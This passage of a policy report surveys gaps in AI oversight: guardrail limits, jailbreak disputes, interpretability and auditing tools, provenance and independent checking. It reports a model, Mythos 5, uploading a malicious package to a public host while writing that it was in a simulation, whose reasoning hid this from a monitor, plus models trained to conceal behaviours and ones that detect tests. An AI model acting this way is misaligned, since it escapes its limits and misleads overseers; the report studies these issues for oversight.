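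His theorem is that no finite set of rules with machine-checkable evidence can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. But anyone who watches a program long enough will see any violation of a simple prohibition. If the requirement is that a program's output must not depend on a secret, no such set of rules can confirm all compliant programs, or even all violations. A time limit makes all these questions answerable, but in the worst case checking takes about as long as running the program.

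This result favours intercepting a forbidden action when a program attempts it over trying to predict whether the program ever will. The result is about worst cases, and Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggest that the difficulty comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. A gatekeeper can also avoid the difficulty by approving only programs on a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, without classifying every program in between.

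### NIST's Gödel-style proof

In June 2026 NIST announced a proof by one of its senior scientists, Apostol Vassilev. He concludes from it that no fixed list of guardrails can withstand every prompt an attacker might write. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), adapts to AI a later version of a 1931 result by the mathematician Kurt Gödel, who showed that a consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

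He assumes a system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. Its policy forbids infinitely many prompts, since anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer. A checker accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. The theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement about the forbidden prompts that it can never verify. The statement he uses is "every program that prints the prompt x is longer than n bits", and the argument has four steps:

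1. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, but there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement is true of infinitely many of them.
2. If the checker could verify the statement for some prompt, a program could search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until it found such a case, and then print the prompt.
3. That program consists of a fixed text and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. For large n, the program is much shorter than n bits.
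4. A short program would then print a prompt that supposedly no short program can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement.

The unverifiable truth is therefore about the length of computer programs, not about whether a guardrail blocks a prompt. Vassilev infers that some prompts will evade any policy, but that doesn't follow from the proof. For example, the theorem applies to the checker of a filter that blocks every prompt, even though nothing gets past that filter. The search in step 2 also assumes that a program can list the forbidden prompts, which is difficult for real filters to do.

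Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for real systems, which limit the length of prompts and so can receive only a finite number of them. A complete list of forbidden prompts could exist in principle, but he argues that nobody has the resources to test every possible prompt. The theorem is weaker evidence that today's guardrails can be broken than AISI's success against every system it tested.

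The proof doesn't show how to construct a successful attack, how many exist, how hard they are to find or how much harm they could do, so defenders may still be able to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. NIST recommends constant red teaming, regular updates to the guardrails, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly. A public buyer should therefore pay for updates as well as for the original filter.

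### No agreed test of effectiveness

On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. The order was a response to what *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) calls a disputed jailbreak. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

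Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the technique exposed no unusual ability, because weaker models found the same flaws and all the models the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

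Anthropic has an obvious interest in this version of events, but no agreed standard existed for showing that either it or the government was wrong. The judgement is hard because, as Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, the same tools help attackers and defenders. Anthropic has since drafted a five-level severity scale for jailbreaks with its industry partners. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily they can learn of it. The scale would help people discuss a particular breach, but it doesn't measure how well a guardrail works overall, and it is being written by companies whose products it would grade.

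Existing measures of effectiveness aren't comparable:

| Measure | Published result | What a buyer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prepared attacks stopped | 95% for Anthropic's first classifiers | How the filter handles new attacks |
| Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | 0.005 for the newer classifiers | How skilled the testers were |
| Expert time to find a universal jailbreak | 40 times longer for one of two models AISI compared | How much harm narrower jailbreaks could do |
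| Share of artificial harmful prompts caught | 94.8% for the nuclear classifier | How it performs on real traffic |

Even counting successful attacks is difficult. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) examined AI graders that sort a model's responses into classes such as evasive or compliant. Some graders label hundreds of responses evasive and almost none compliant, which may mean they misclassified successful attacks. Printing the count for each class takes little effort and shows when people should check the labels by hand.

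A law that requires "effective guardrails" leaves companies and inspectors to argue over which measure counts. If the law instead requires a 95 per cent catch rate, a supplier can comply by testing against easy attacks or by blocking nearly everything. The benefits office has the same problem when two suppliers each choose which figure to quote. A usable test would need hidden samples of harmful and ordinary requests, a fixed amount of red teaming with stated access, and human checks on the graders. Testers would have to repeat it after major updates. Federal purchasing is one place to use such a test. According to NIST, CAISI already has an agreement to support evaluation during procurement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the government.

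### Grading the gap

There is no agreed test of guardrails, and developing one is the best candidate for public money among the tools in this section. Every buyer and regulator would benefit from a shared test, but each supplier has reason to prefer its own test. CAISI has tested safeguards before, and the NNSA project suggests how other agencies could contribute secret knowledge.

Filters that block weapons-related requests are in use and have become cheap to run, but they have not been shown to prevent harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found in its second key update that it is "often uncertain how effective current measures are at preventing harms". Public money could pay for independent tests of these filters on real traffic, under strict privacy rules. The tests could report error rates for the professions most affected by false flags. Developing limits that survive further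 training of an open-weight model will require basic research.

Permissions and sandboxes are built on mature technology, and the benefits office can use both now. It mostly lacks engineering help to turn written rules into enforced limits, and field trials that measure how much useful work those limits prevent. Runtime intervention is less developed for agents than for text. Researchers would need to show that a control can stop harmful sequences of actions in time without delaying too many ordinary claims.

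## Explaining why a model behaved as it did

Limits can keep an agent's mistake from doing much damage, but the fault remains until someone finds its cause. Suppose the benefits agent has been refusing far too many self-employed claimants. The office's risk manager wants to know why, whether the same fault will cause problems elsewhere, and whether the supplier's repair removed it or only hid it.

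The easiest approach is to read the agent's own account, but this can mislead. In one incident that Anthropic investigated in 2026, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository while repeatedly writing that it was on a simulated internet. Anthropic later ran one of its AI monitors on the transcript, and the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic deleted the written reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

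### Correlation and cause

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A feature is a pattern in those numbers that corresponds to something recognisable. Suppose researchers find two features in the benefits agent's model, one for self-employment and one for a missing payslip.

Of 1,000 old claims, 100 come from self-employed people, and 90 of those lack a payslip. Of the other 900 claims, 18 lack one. The agent refuses every claim without a payslip and approves the rest, so it refuses 90 per cent of self-employed claimants and 2 per cent of everyone else. The self-employment feature strongly predicts refusals, and someone using a tool that only reads activations could easily mistake it for the reason. To check whether it is, the researchers switch off one feature at a time and rerun the 90 refused claims from self-employed people.

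| Change inside the model | Claims still refused |
|---|---|
| None | 90 |
| Self-employment feature switched off | 90 |
| Missing-payslip feature switched off | 0 |

Missing payslips cause the refusals, and self-employment is only correlated with them. Deleting the claimant's occupation from the form would therefore help nobody, but telling the agent to accept tax returns instead of payslips might help all 90 claimants.

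Switching features off can also mislead. If either of two features is enough to cause a refusal, switching off only one changes nothing, although both matter. Forcing an activation to a value it never has in normal use may disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the question. These experiments still provide much better evidence than reading activations alone. DARPA's *AI Forge*, a guide for university research teams, criticizes many current methods for showing only correlations.

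### Methods that use a model's internals

To build a probe, researchers label a set of inputs, such as 1,000 letters, half of which contain a hidden instruction. They run the model on each letter, save the activations and train a small classifier to predict the label from them. Then they test the classifier on new letters. If it predicts their labels accurately, the activations contain information about hidden instructions, though the model may not use that information. A probe can still flag problems using little compute, as one does in Anthropic's newer jailbreak filters.

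A probe finds only what its builder thought to label. A sparse autoencoder, also called a sparse feature dictionary, finds patterns without labels. Researchers train a second network to rewrite each activation x as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

where each d is a fixed pattern and each f is the strength of that pattern in the activation. There may be many thousands of patterns, but the training pushes most of the strengths to zero, so only a few patterns describe any one activation. People or language models then name each pattern after reading the texts that activate it most. The names are guesses, and a pattern called "self-employment" might really respond to the word "invoice".

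Dictionaries have not proved clearly better than simpler tools for detecting concepts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared the two in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) under four difficult conditions: little data, very uneven classes, wrong labels, and new data unlike the training data. The dictionaries did better on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of simpler methods did not consistently improve results.

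Researchers use circuit tracing to try to recover the steps between a model's input and its answer. They replace parts of the model with an approximation built from features they can name. For a single prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and discard the weak links. The resulting diagram might run from "no payslip" through "income unproven" to "refuse". They then suppress a feature in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts. Without this check, the diagram may describe only the approximation. A diagram for one prompt also falls far short of explaining why an agent failed after a thousand actions.

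### Analysis from outside

An office that reaches its agent through a supplier's online service usually can't see activations, but it can change the input and compare the results. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this method:

1. Run the model on many prompts and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Have a second model read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour.
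3. Have an investigating agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, rerun it and measure how often the behaviour occurs.
4. Have a separate judge, also a model, score how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed a function called randomNum(max, min) in a short piece of code. In 26 of 30 responses, it stated that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the real range is 2 to 11. After the investigator renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had caused it. An investigation costs roughly $1 to $2 in fees for the investigating model, excluding the cost of running the model under study. The benefits office could run the same kind of test on a refused claim by changing the occupation, then restoring it and adding a payslip.

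Long tasks are harder to investigate because the cause may lie hundreds of steps before the failure. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from several points in the incident with edited evidence. In reruns from just before the model committed to the upload, signs that its target was real raised the share of runs in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45 per cent. Only a blunt statement that it had reached a live public host stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route.

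A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model in 90 per cent of reruns when it was the last message before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. An office that fixes its agent by adding a rule to the instructions should therefore test whether the rule still works late in a long claim.

### Tests on known faults

Researchers can test whether a method finds faults in models by planting some. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russian interests. They trained the models not to confess. In each run, an investigating agent questioned a model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent ran 16 times per model with each set of tools, for a total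 of 896 runs per set.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue raw text | No | 58.0% |
| Have it write the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Write the start of its answer for it | No | 51.6% |
| Push its activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools used another model to generate many varied prompts. Without that help, the investigating agent did no better with the same techniques than with chat alone. Some suppliers also don't let customers control a model's input this closely.

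Tools that use a model's internals raised the agent's average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent when the model had learned its hidden behaviour from documents describing it and had milder training against confessing. When that training was stronger, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. Pushing models towards honesty often made them confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on those false leads.

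Planted faults may be unusually easy to find by examining a model's internals, because narrow training can leave obvious traces in the activations. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested three tools on behaviour that had arisen naturally: a sparse dictionary, a tool that describes activations in sentences, and one that answers questions about them. They gave an agent a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour substantially. They had already run every edit, so they knew the answers.

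On 1,294 such predictions about Gemma 3, none of the tools helped. The score was the chance that the agent would rate a randomly chosen true prediction above a false one. Across all the settings tested, the tools changed this score by between −1.2 and +0.4 percentage points, and every 95 per cent interval included zero. The sentence-writing tool's output usually included both the edited detail and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that mattered. The agent had to guess the cause from correlations, as in the payslip example.

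The test excluded tools that alter activations, because using one comes close to running the experiment itself. The result therefore doesn't cover the final step of circuit tracing. It also doesn't cover a newer method from *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), which briefly retrains a model on a small, fixed set of examples. The method exposed hidden behaviours in controlled settings without any knowledge of what triggers them, but no one has yet compared it with other methods.

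### Provenance

Finding that missing payslips cause refusals doesn't explain how the agent came to treat them that way. To learn this, the office needs the system's provenance, a record of the data, models and code it was built from and of what changed between versions.

Suppose refusals jump after a weekend in which the supplier installed a new model, the office edited the agent's instructions and a contractor replaced the software that reads scanned letters. If the old versions still exist, the office can rerun 200 claims on all eight combinations of old and new parts. It needs all eight because the new model might fail only with the new scanning software. If the supplier has deleted the old model, the office may learn that the new instructions raise refusals, but not whether they would have done so with the old model. Without any record of the changes, it might not know there were three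 to test.

DARPA wants a provenance record to show exactly what is running, which parts people wrote and which AI wrote, what has changed since the last version, and how the change affects risk. AI-written parts matter because one model's flawed output can become another's training data. Cryptographic signatures can show that nobody has altered a file since it was signed, but not that its contents were sound. To find out what an update did, the office would also have to run the same tests on the old and new versions.

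Outsiders rarely have a record of how a model was trained. Järviniemi and colleagues could change the facts and instructions they gave Mythos 5, but they noted that checking whether its safety training caused its behavior would require "detailed information about the training process". Anthropic, which had that information, had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without certain exercises in respecting boundaries, partly because staff found it more usable.

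After the incidents, Anthropic went back to a copy saved midway through training and continued training it with more of these exercises. It then compared how much three models distorted their reasoning to justify continuing a task, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The saved copy averaged about 5.2, the copy with the additional exercises 2.8, and the released model 4.1. Anthropic now thinks leaving the exercises out was a mistake. The comparison used only 12 simulated scenarios, with a model as the grader. Anthropic found no single root cause, but it could make the comparison only because it had kept the saved copy.

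### Is interpretability the missing foundation?

DARPA sees causal interpretability as the foundation for auditable AI. Behavioural tests cover only the situations that testers create, and a model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested. If researchers could reliably read the model's internals, they might find signs of this even when its written output doesn't mention the test. They might also see whether a repair had removed a fault or only trained the model to hide it.

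The case for funding behavioural testing instead is that it gives policymakers more for their money. Editing a prompt and comparing the responses costs little, requires no access to trade secrets and directly measures the behaviour that affects people. The benefits office can see that refusal rates of 90 and 2 per cent are a problem before anyone has identified a feature inside the model. In AuditBench, too, the most successful tools did not examine the model's internals.

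Supporters of interpretability can reply that these studies favour outside methods because they examine behaviour that a change in the prompt can explain. Karvonen and colleagues accept this limitation. For example, a model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so, and researchers can't delete that suspicion from the prompt. But in such cases, researchers also have no independent way to check an internal tool's output. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated in its reasoning, Anthropic's tool for describing activations gave signs that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce made-up descriptions.

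Some researchers value tools that examine a model's internals mainly for suggesting causes for people to test. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which such a tool had found the cause of a strange behaviour. They gave two Claude models only a description of each behaviour and asked them to guess the cause. In every case, each model's first three guesses included the published cause in at least 60 per cent of attempts. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, but they weaken the claim that finding those causes required access to the internals.

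The evidence favours behavioural experiments when an agency has to explain a fault this year. The case against long-term research on internals is much weaker, because better behavioural tests may never reveal what stays hidden whenever a model detects a test. The claim about value for money is plausible but unproven, since neither study compared the full costs of the two approaches, including staff and access.

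### Grading the gap

Editing inputs already explains many chatbot failures in short exchanges. For agents on long tasks, the method is still limited to the laboratory, and field trials would show how often it finds a cause that leads to a successful repair. Agencies would need a copy of the system that they can safely rerun, and they could require one in the contract.

Tools that read a model's internals are unproven on faults that arise naturally. Public money could pay for a shared collection of real faults with known causes, and for testing every new tool on it against the best method that doesn't look inside the model. No tool yet gives dependable warning of a failure before it happens. Developing one needs basic research, which DARPA's AI Forge programme and NSF's shared infrastructure for studying models could support.

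Much of the work of tracking provenance is ordinary engineering, but buyers can't do it themselves because suppliers hold the records and decide how long to keep old versions. A contract can require notice of updates and access to the previous version for a fixed period. Tracing a particular behaviour to the training data that caused it is still a research problem, even for a developer with complete records.

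## Checking developers' claims independently

A contract can give the benefits office access to its supplier's records and old model versions, but someone without a stake in the sale still has to examine them. That checker needs access to the system, legal protection, funding that doesn't come from the supplier, and agreed methods. Accreditation would help the office identify competent checkers.

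### What a checker needs

*Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reports that private auditors can typically use only public APIs, the online services open to any customer. With this access, an auditor can run 2,000 old claims through a model and count the errors, but can't switch off a guardrail to see what the model does without it, or test a model before release.

European rules go somewhat further. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), the EU's code of practice asks developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to give outside evaluators free access. The EU AI Act also requires a "conformity assessment" for systems that decide who is eligible for social benefits. The Act lets suppliers of these systems do the assessment themselves, although Fortune calls it external.

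Testers need legal protection because trying to break a model's safeguards may violate the supplier's terms of use. In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research. But the policy doesn't stop companies from suing testers or closing their accounts, and a study of unfair benefit decisions may not count as security research. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements*, part of an earlier Commerce Department report on AI accountability, also found that too few people are qualified to do such work and recommended investment in training.

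An auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. CAISI avoids this conflict of interest because Congress funds it. For private assessors, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund run by an independent non-profit, with published criteria for who qualifies. The AI Safety Fund, which the non-profit Meridian Institute initially ran, is a precedent.

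Methods for checking developers' claims are only partly settled. NIST's guide to automated benchmarks is a voluntary draft, and *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* (Lane, 2024) lists testing methods among the topics that urgently need standards. A new non-profit, the AI Verification and Research Institute, is trying to set standards for audits but does not perform audits itself. Its founder, Miles Brundage, used to head policy research at OpenAI.

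The United States has no federal accreditation for AI auditors, but some private organizations run their own schemes. The engineering association IEEE, for example, charges new lead assessors $999 a year for a licence to assess the ethics of AI products. A buyer would still have to find out whether a licensed assessor can test an AI agent.

### What auditors' tools leave out

For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2025) catalogued 435 AI audit tools and interviewed 35 auditors. Many of the tools help auditors set standards or evaluate a system. The interviews suggested that auditors also need help with other work, from discovering harms to getting them addressed.

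In the benefits office, an evaluation tool could measure how often the agent wrongly refuses a claim. It wouldn't find the claimants who gave up before a decision, or help them get their money. A count of tools doesn't measure their quality, and 35 interviews can't show how common each problem is. But the study is good evidence that funding more evaluation software would leave much of an auditor's work unsupported.

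### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI gets much better access than private auditors usually do. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026.

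The new agreements cover tests before and after release, as well as joint research. Developers may supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). CAISI can also test in classified settings and bring in other agencies through a task force called TRAINS. By the time it announced the agreements, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

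CAISI doesn't depend on developers for money, but it does need their cooperation, because they can refuse it access to their models. The UK's AISI has the same weakness. This year Anthropic kept a new Claude model out of AISI's pre-release testing.

The public also sees little of CAISI's testing. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 came out in July, so any such instruction either had exceptions or didn't last. That assessment includes benchmark scores for American models, but not what CAISI found when it tested those models before release.

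### The June 2026 order

Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, gave intelligence and security agencies the leading role in a second route to unreleased models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* contains the full text. Within 60 days, the Treasury, NSA and CISA had to set up a process with these steps:

1. The government measures models' cyber capabilities with classified benchmarks and sets a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model".
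2. A developer may ask whether a model in development meets that definition. The director of NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

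The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, is only one of the bodies the lead agencies consult. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, notes that NSA has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it. NSA has disclosed little about its work under the framework. Kosiba, an agency official, spoke publicly in August about conversations with developers but did not say whether any had given NSA an unreleased model, according to Defense One (2026).

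The framework's benchmarks cover cyber capabilities, so a model could go through the whole process without anyone checking whether it treats benefit claimants fairly. On 4 August, officials told companies that open-weight models were exempt for now (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*).

### The dispute over licensing

The order says its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or preclearance for AI models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed either without a statute. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve companies' releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

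Critics on both left and right think the government has created a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) relies mainly on two events. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led the company to withdraw them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a wider release.

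In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". He considers it worse in some ways than the approval of medicines by the Food and Drug Administration, because that agency at least has an established procedure and must give technical reasons.

The critics are right that a company can't treat a request as purely voluntary when the government has just forced a competitor's product off the market. The evidence is weaker for Londoño's further claim that companies that refuse testing will probably face retaliation. He himself reports that Anthropic said it had worked with officials to test the model and been assured it was safe. The episode therefore suggests that cooperation offers a company little protection. It doesn't show what happens to a company that refuses, and neither does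 OpenAI's case, because OpenAI agreed.

The lack of published reasons matters more than the label to someone who wants independent evidence. A formal licence would at least normally come with criteria that outsiders could check the decision against.

### The withheld records

The administration said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents. In early September the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the text, the names of the participants and the legal basis (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government then declined to produce key documents despite an agreement the two sides had reached that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

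Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's letter of 30 October. It lists 30 records with a total of 60 pages, all withheld in full:

| Record | Pages | Main grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberations |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
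| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

The government was clearing partners for early access more than a month before the date on the framework. The draft order is the only record the government identified as covering its legal authority. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

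Participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, can see the unpublished framework, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the text published.

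The good reasons for keeping test questions secret don't justify hiding everything else. De Mooy notes that export-control rules have long published technical thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. She wants the same approach for AI, which could be done without revealing any test questions: public categories of capability that trigger a review, a time limit with release as the default, criteria for choosing partners, a way to appeal, and yearly figures on reviews and their outcomes.

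### Testing without sharing secrets

The AI developer wants to protect its model, and the benefits office has to protect its claimants' medical letters. On 27 March CAISI announced a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes open-source software for cases like this. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the aim as rigorous measurement even when the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential.

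One technique uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read. A test in the benefits office could work like this:

1. The office and the supplier agree on a test program and on which results may leave the enclave.
2. The hardware produces a cryptographic proof of which program it is running, and both sides check it.
3. The office sends its encrypted claims and the supplier sends its encrypted model. The enclave decrypts them and runs the test.
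4. Only the agreed results come out, such as the error rate for each group of claimants.

This would also protect CAISI's private test questions when it tests American models. OpenMined tried the technique in a small pilot with staff from AISI and Anthropic, described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The pilot used an open-source model in place of Anthropic's own and a biology dataset from AISI. OpenMined said such methods had not been proven practical, and it used the pilot to find the remaining security problems. It has separately announced a double-blind test of a proprietary model.

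Confidentiality can make the evaluation worse. If only a score leaves the enclave, testers can't search the agent's transcripts for cheating. The two sides would have to agree beforehand either to release some transcripts or to run the search inside the enclave.

### Evaluation before purchase

Nine days before the OpenMined announcement, CAISI announced an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA) concerning USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try out and adopt AI systems. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI will help develop ways to evaluate performance and security in agencies' real workflows. The planned products are guidelines for assessment before deployment and tools for agencies to measure performance afterwards.

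Of the federal arrangements described here, this one comes closest to what the benefits office needs. A buyer can refuse to pay until a supplier provides access, whereas CAISI has to ask developers for it. Agencies could also share the cost of a test. But the announcement does not make evaluation a condition of purchase or set a minimum score for it. GSA describes faster adoption as part of the goal, so the same office would be both encouraging agencies to use AI and helping them find reasons not to use it.

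### The case for a clearinghouse

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh (Federation of American Scientists, September 2026), proposes a new federal body that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. This clearinghouse is unrelated to the one for software vulnerabilities in the June order.

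**In several other industries, an outsider has the authority to check producers' claims, but no one has a general authority of that kind over AI models.** Garcia and Siegel Singh cite cars, toys, aircraft, medicines and company accounts as cases where producers aren't allowed to vouch for themselves. The contrast with AI is less sharp than they suggest. American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government tests some of them later. Public companies choose and pay their auditors, though a board under government oversight supervises those auditors.

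Outside testing of AI systems happens when developers allow it, and the public often can't see the results. These limits are enough to support the case for independent checks. AI safety claims don't depend entirely on tests by developers or vendors they select, given CAISI's 40 evaluations and AISI's published work.

**Federal agencies can no longer be counted on for neutral technical oversight.** The memo cites two Supreme Court decisions in support of this premise. *Loper Bright* ended the rule that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. Garcia and Siegel Singh conclude that private auditors should do the testing under federal oversight. But a president who can pressure an agency can also pressure a government-overseen clearinghouse, for instance over which auditors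 to accredit. The premise supports protecting the clearinghouse's leaders and publishing its decisions more than it supports moving the tests to private firms.

An auditor is plausibly more honest if the company it audits doesn't choose it, because it would not lose its next assignment by writing a harsh report. Unlike ordinary financial auditing, the plan separates payment from the choice of auditor.

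The opt-in fee is a weakness because a developer that expects a bad report can stay out and save the money. The companies most in need of an audit may therefore be the least likely to get one. With few members, the fees might not cover the cost of accrediting auditors. Congress could make membership compulsory, or federal buyers could require an audit, which would give companies a commercial reason to join.

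Neutral assignment reduces capture but doesn't remove it. A few developers would provide nearly all the fees, and they could threaten to leave together if the standards became too strict. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warned that government licensing can become a "competitive moat" for established companies. High audit fees could have the same effect. Fees that rise with a company's revenue would help.

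Developers can reasonably object that each new auditor with access to an unreleased model increases the risk of a leak. Enclaves may eventually reduce that risk. Until they do, the clearinghouse would have to restrict the most sensitive audits to a few firms with strong security, which would limit competition between auditors.

The hardest objection to answer is that independent checks are too slow. Even CAISI's quick assessments go out of date within weeks. A full audit of every version would either delay releases or describe products that customers no longer use. Auditors could instead examine a developer's testing procedures once a year and run a short set of tests on each major release. That would be faster, but a developer with good procedures could still release an unsafe model.

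Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a rival proposal that relies more on the market. The government would set the outcomes that AI systems must achieve, and licensed private organisations would compete to verify them. Companies that opt in would get a mark of trust and more legal certainty. Independent verifiers are also central to a draft House bill from June 2026, according to Airia's *Who Are Independent Verification Organizations and What Do They Audit?* (2026). Competition could make verification cheaper and faster, but developers who can choose their verifier have a reason to choose a lenient one. The clearinghouse is meant to prevent this.

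### Grading the gap

Independent checking is mostly out of reach, mainly because the institutions to support it are lacking. Skilled evaluators can already test many capabilities and find weaknesses in guardrails, but they need permission, protection from lawsuits and someone to pay them. Research grants can't supply permission or legal protection, but Congress could, by requiring access to the most capable models and protecting good-faith testers. For ordinary purchases, the benefits office can demand access in the contract and pay a checker from its own budget without waiting for Congress.

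Current testing methods would limit what these institutions could achieve. Accredited auditors, like anyone else, would struggle to assess models that recognise a test and to detect failures too rare to appear in one. An official certificate might then make a buyer more confident than the evidence justifies. Accreditation should therefore start with narrow claims that auditors can already check, such as an error rate on a specified kind of statement.

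Confidential testing in enclaves is limited to the laboratory. Public money could pay for field trials with real agency data and for training more auditors. A clearinghouse would also need start-up money before fees came in, and a small trial with a few volunteer developers would show whether neutral assignment works fast enough.

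## Deciding which gaps to fill first

Field trials of secure enclaves, a shared test of guardrails, and basic research on models that recognise when they are being tested would all compete for federal research money. Government advisers disagree about which to fund first, partly because they worry about different harms and make different guesses about what research can achieve and who else would pay for it.

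### The AI Action Plan's list

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is the nearest thing to an official list of the gaps. It calls for:

- research on interpretability, on control (keeping a system within limits even if it works against them) and on robustness against attackers, in a programme led by DARPA with CAISI and NSF;
- a better science of measurement, guidelines that help agencies run their own evaluations, and secure testbeds for trying out AI in fields such as farming and healthcare;
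- plans for responding to AI incidents, and a centre for sharing information about threats to AI in critical infrastructure;
- government tests of advanced models for cyber risks and for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons risks.

The plan does not rank these items or set funding amounts for them. It justifies the research on interpretability, control and robustness mainly on national security grounds. Developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake.

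### An expert survey

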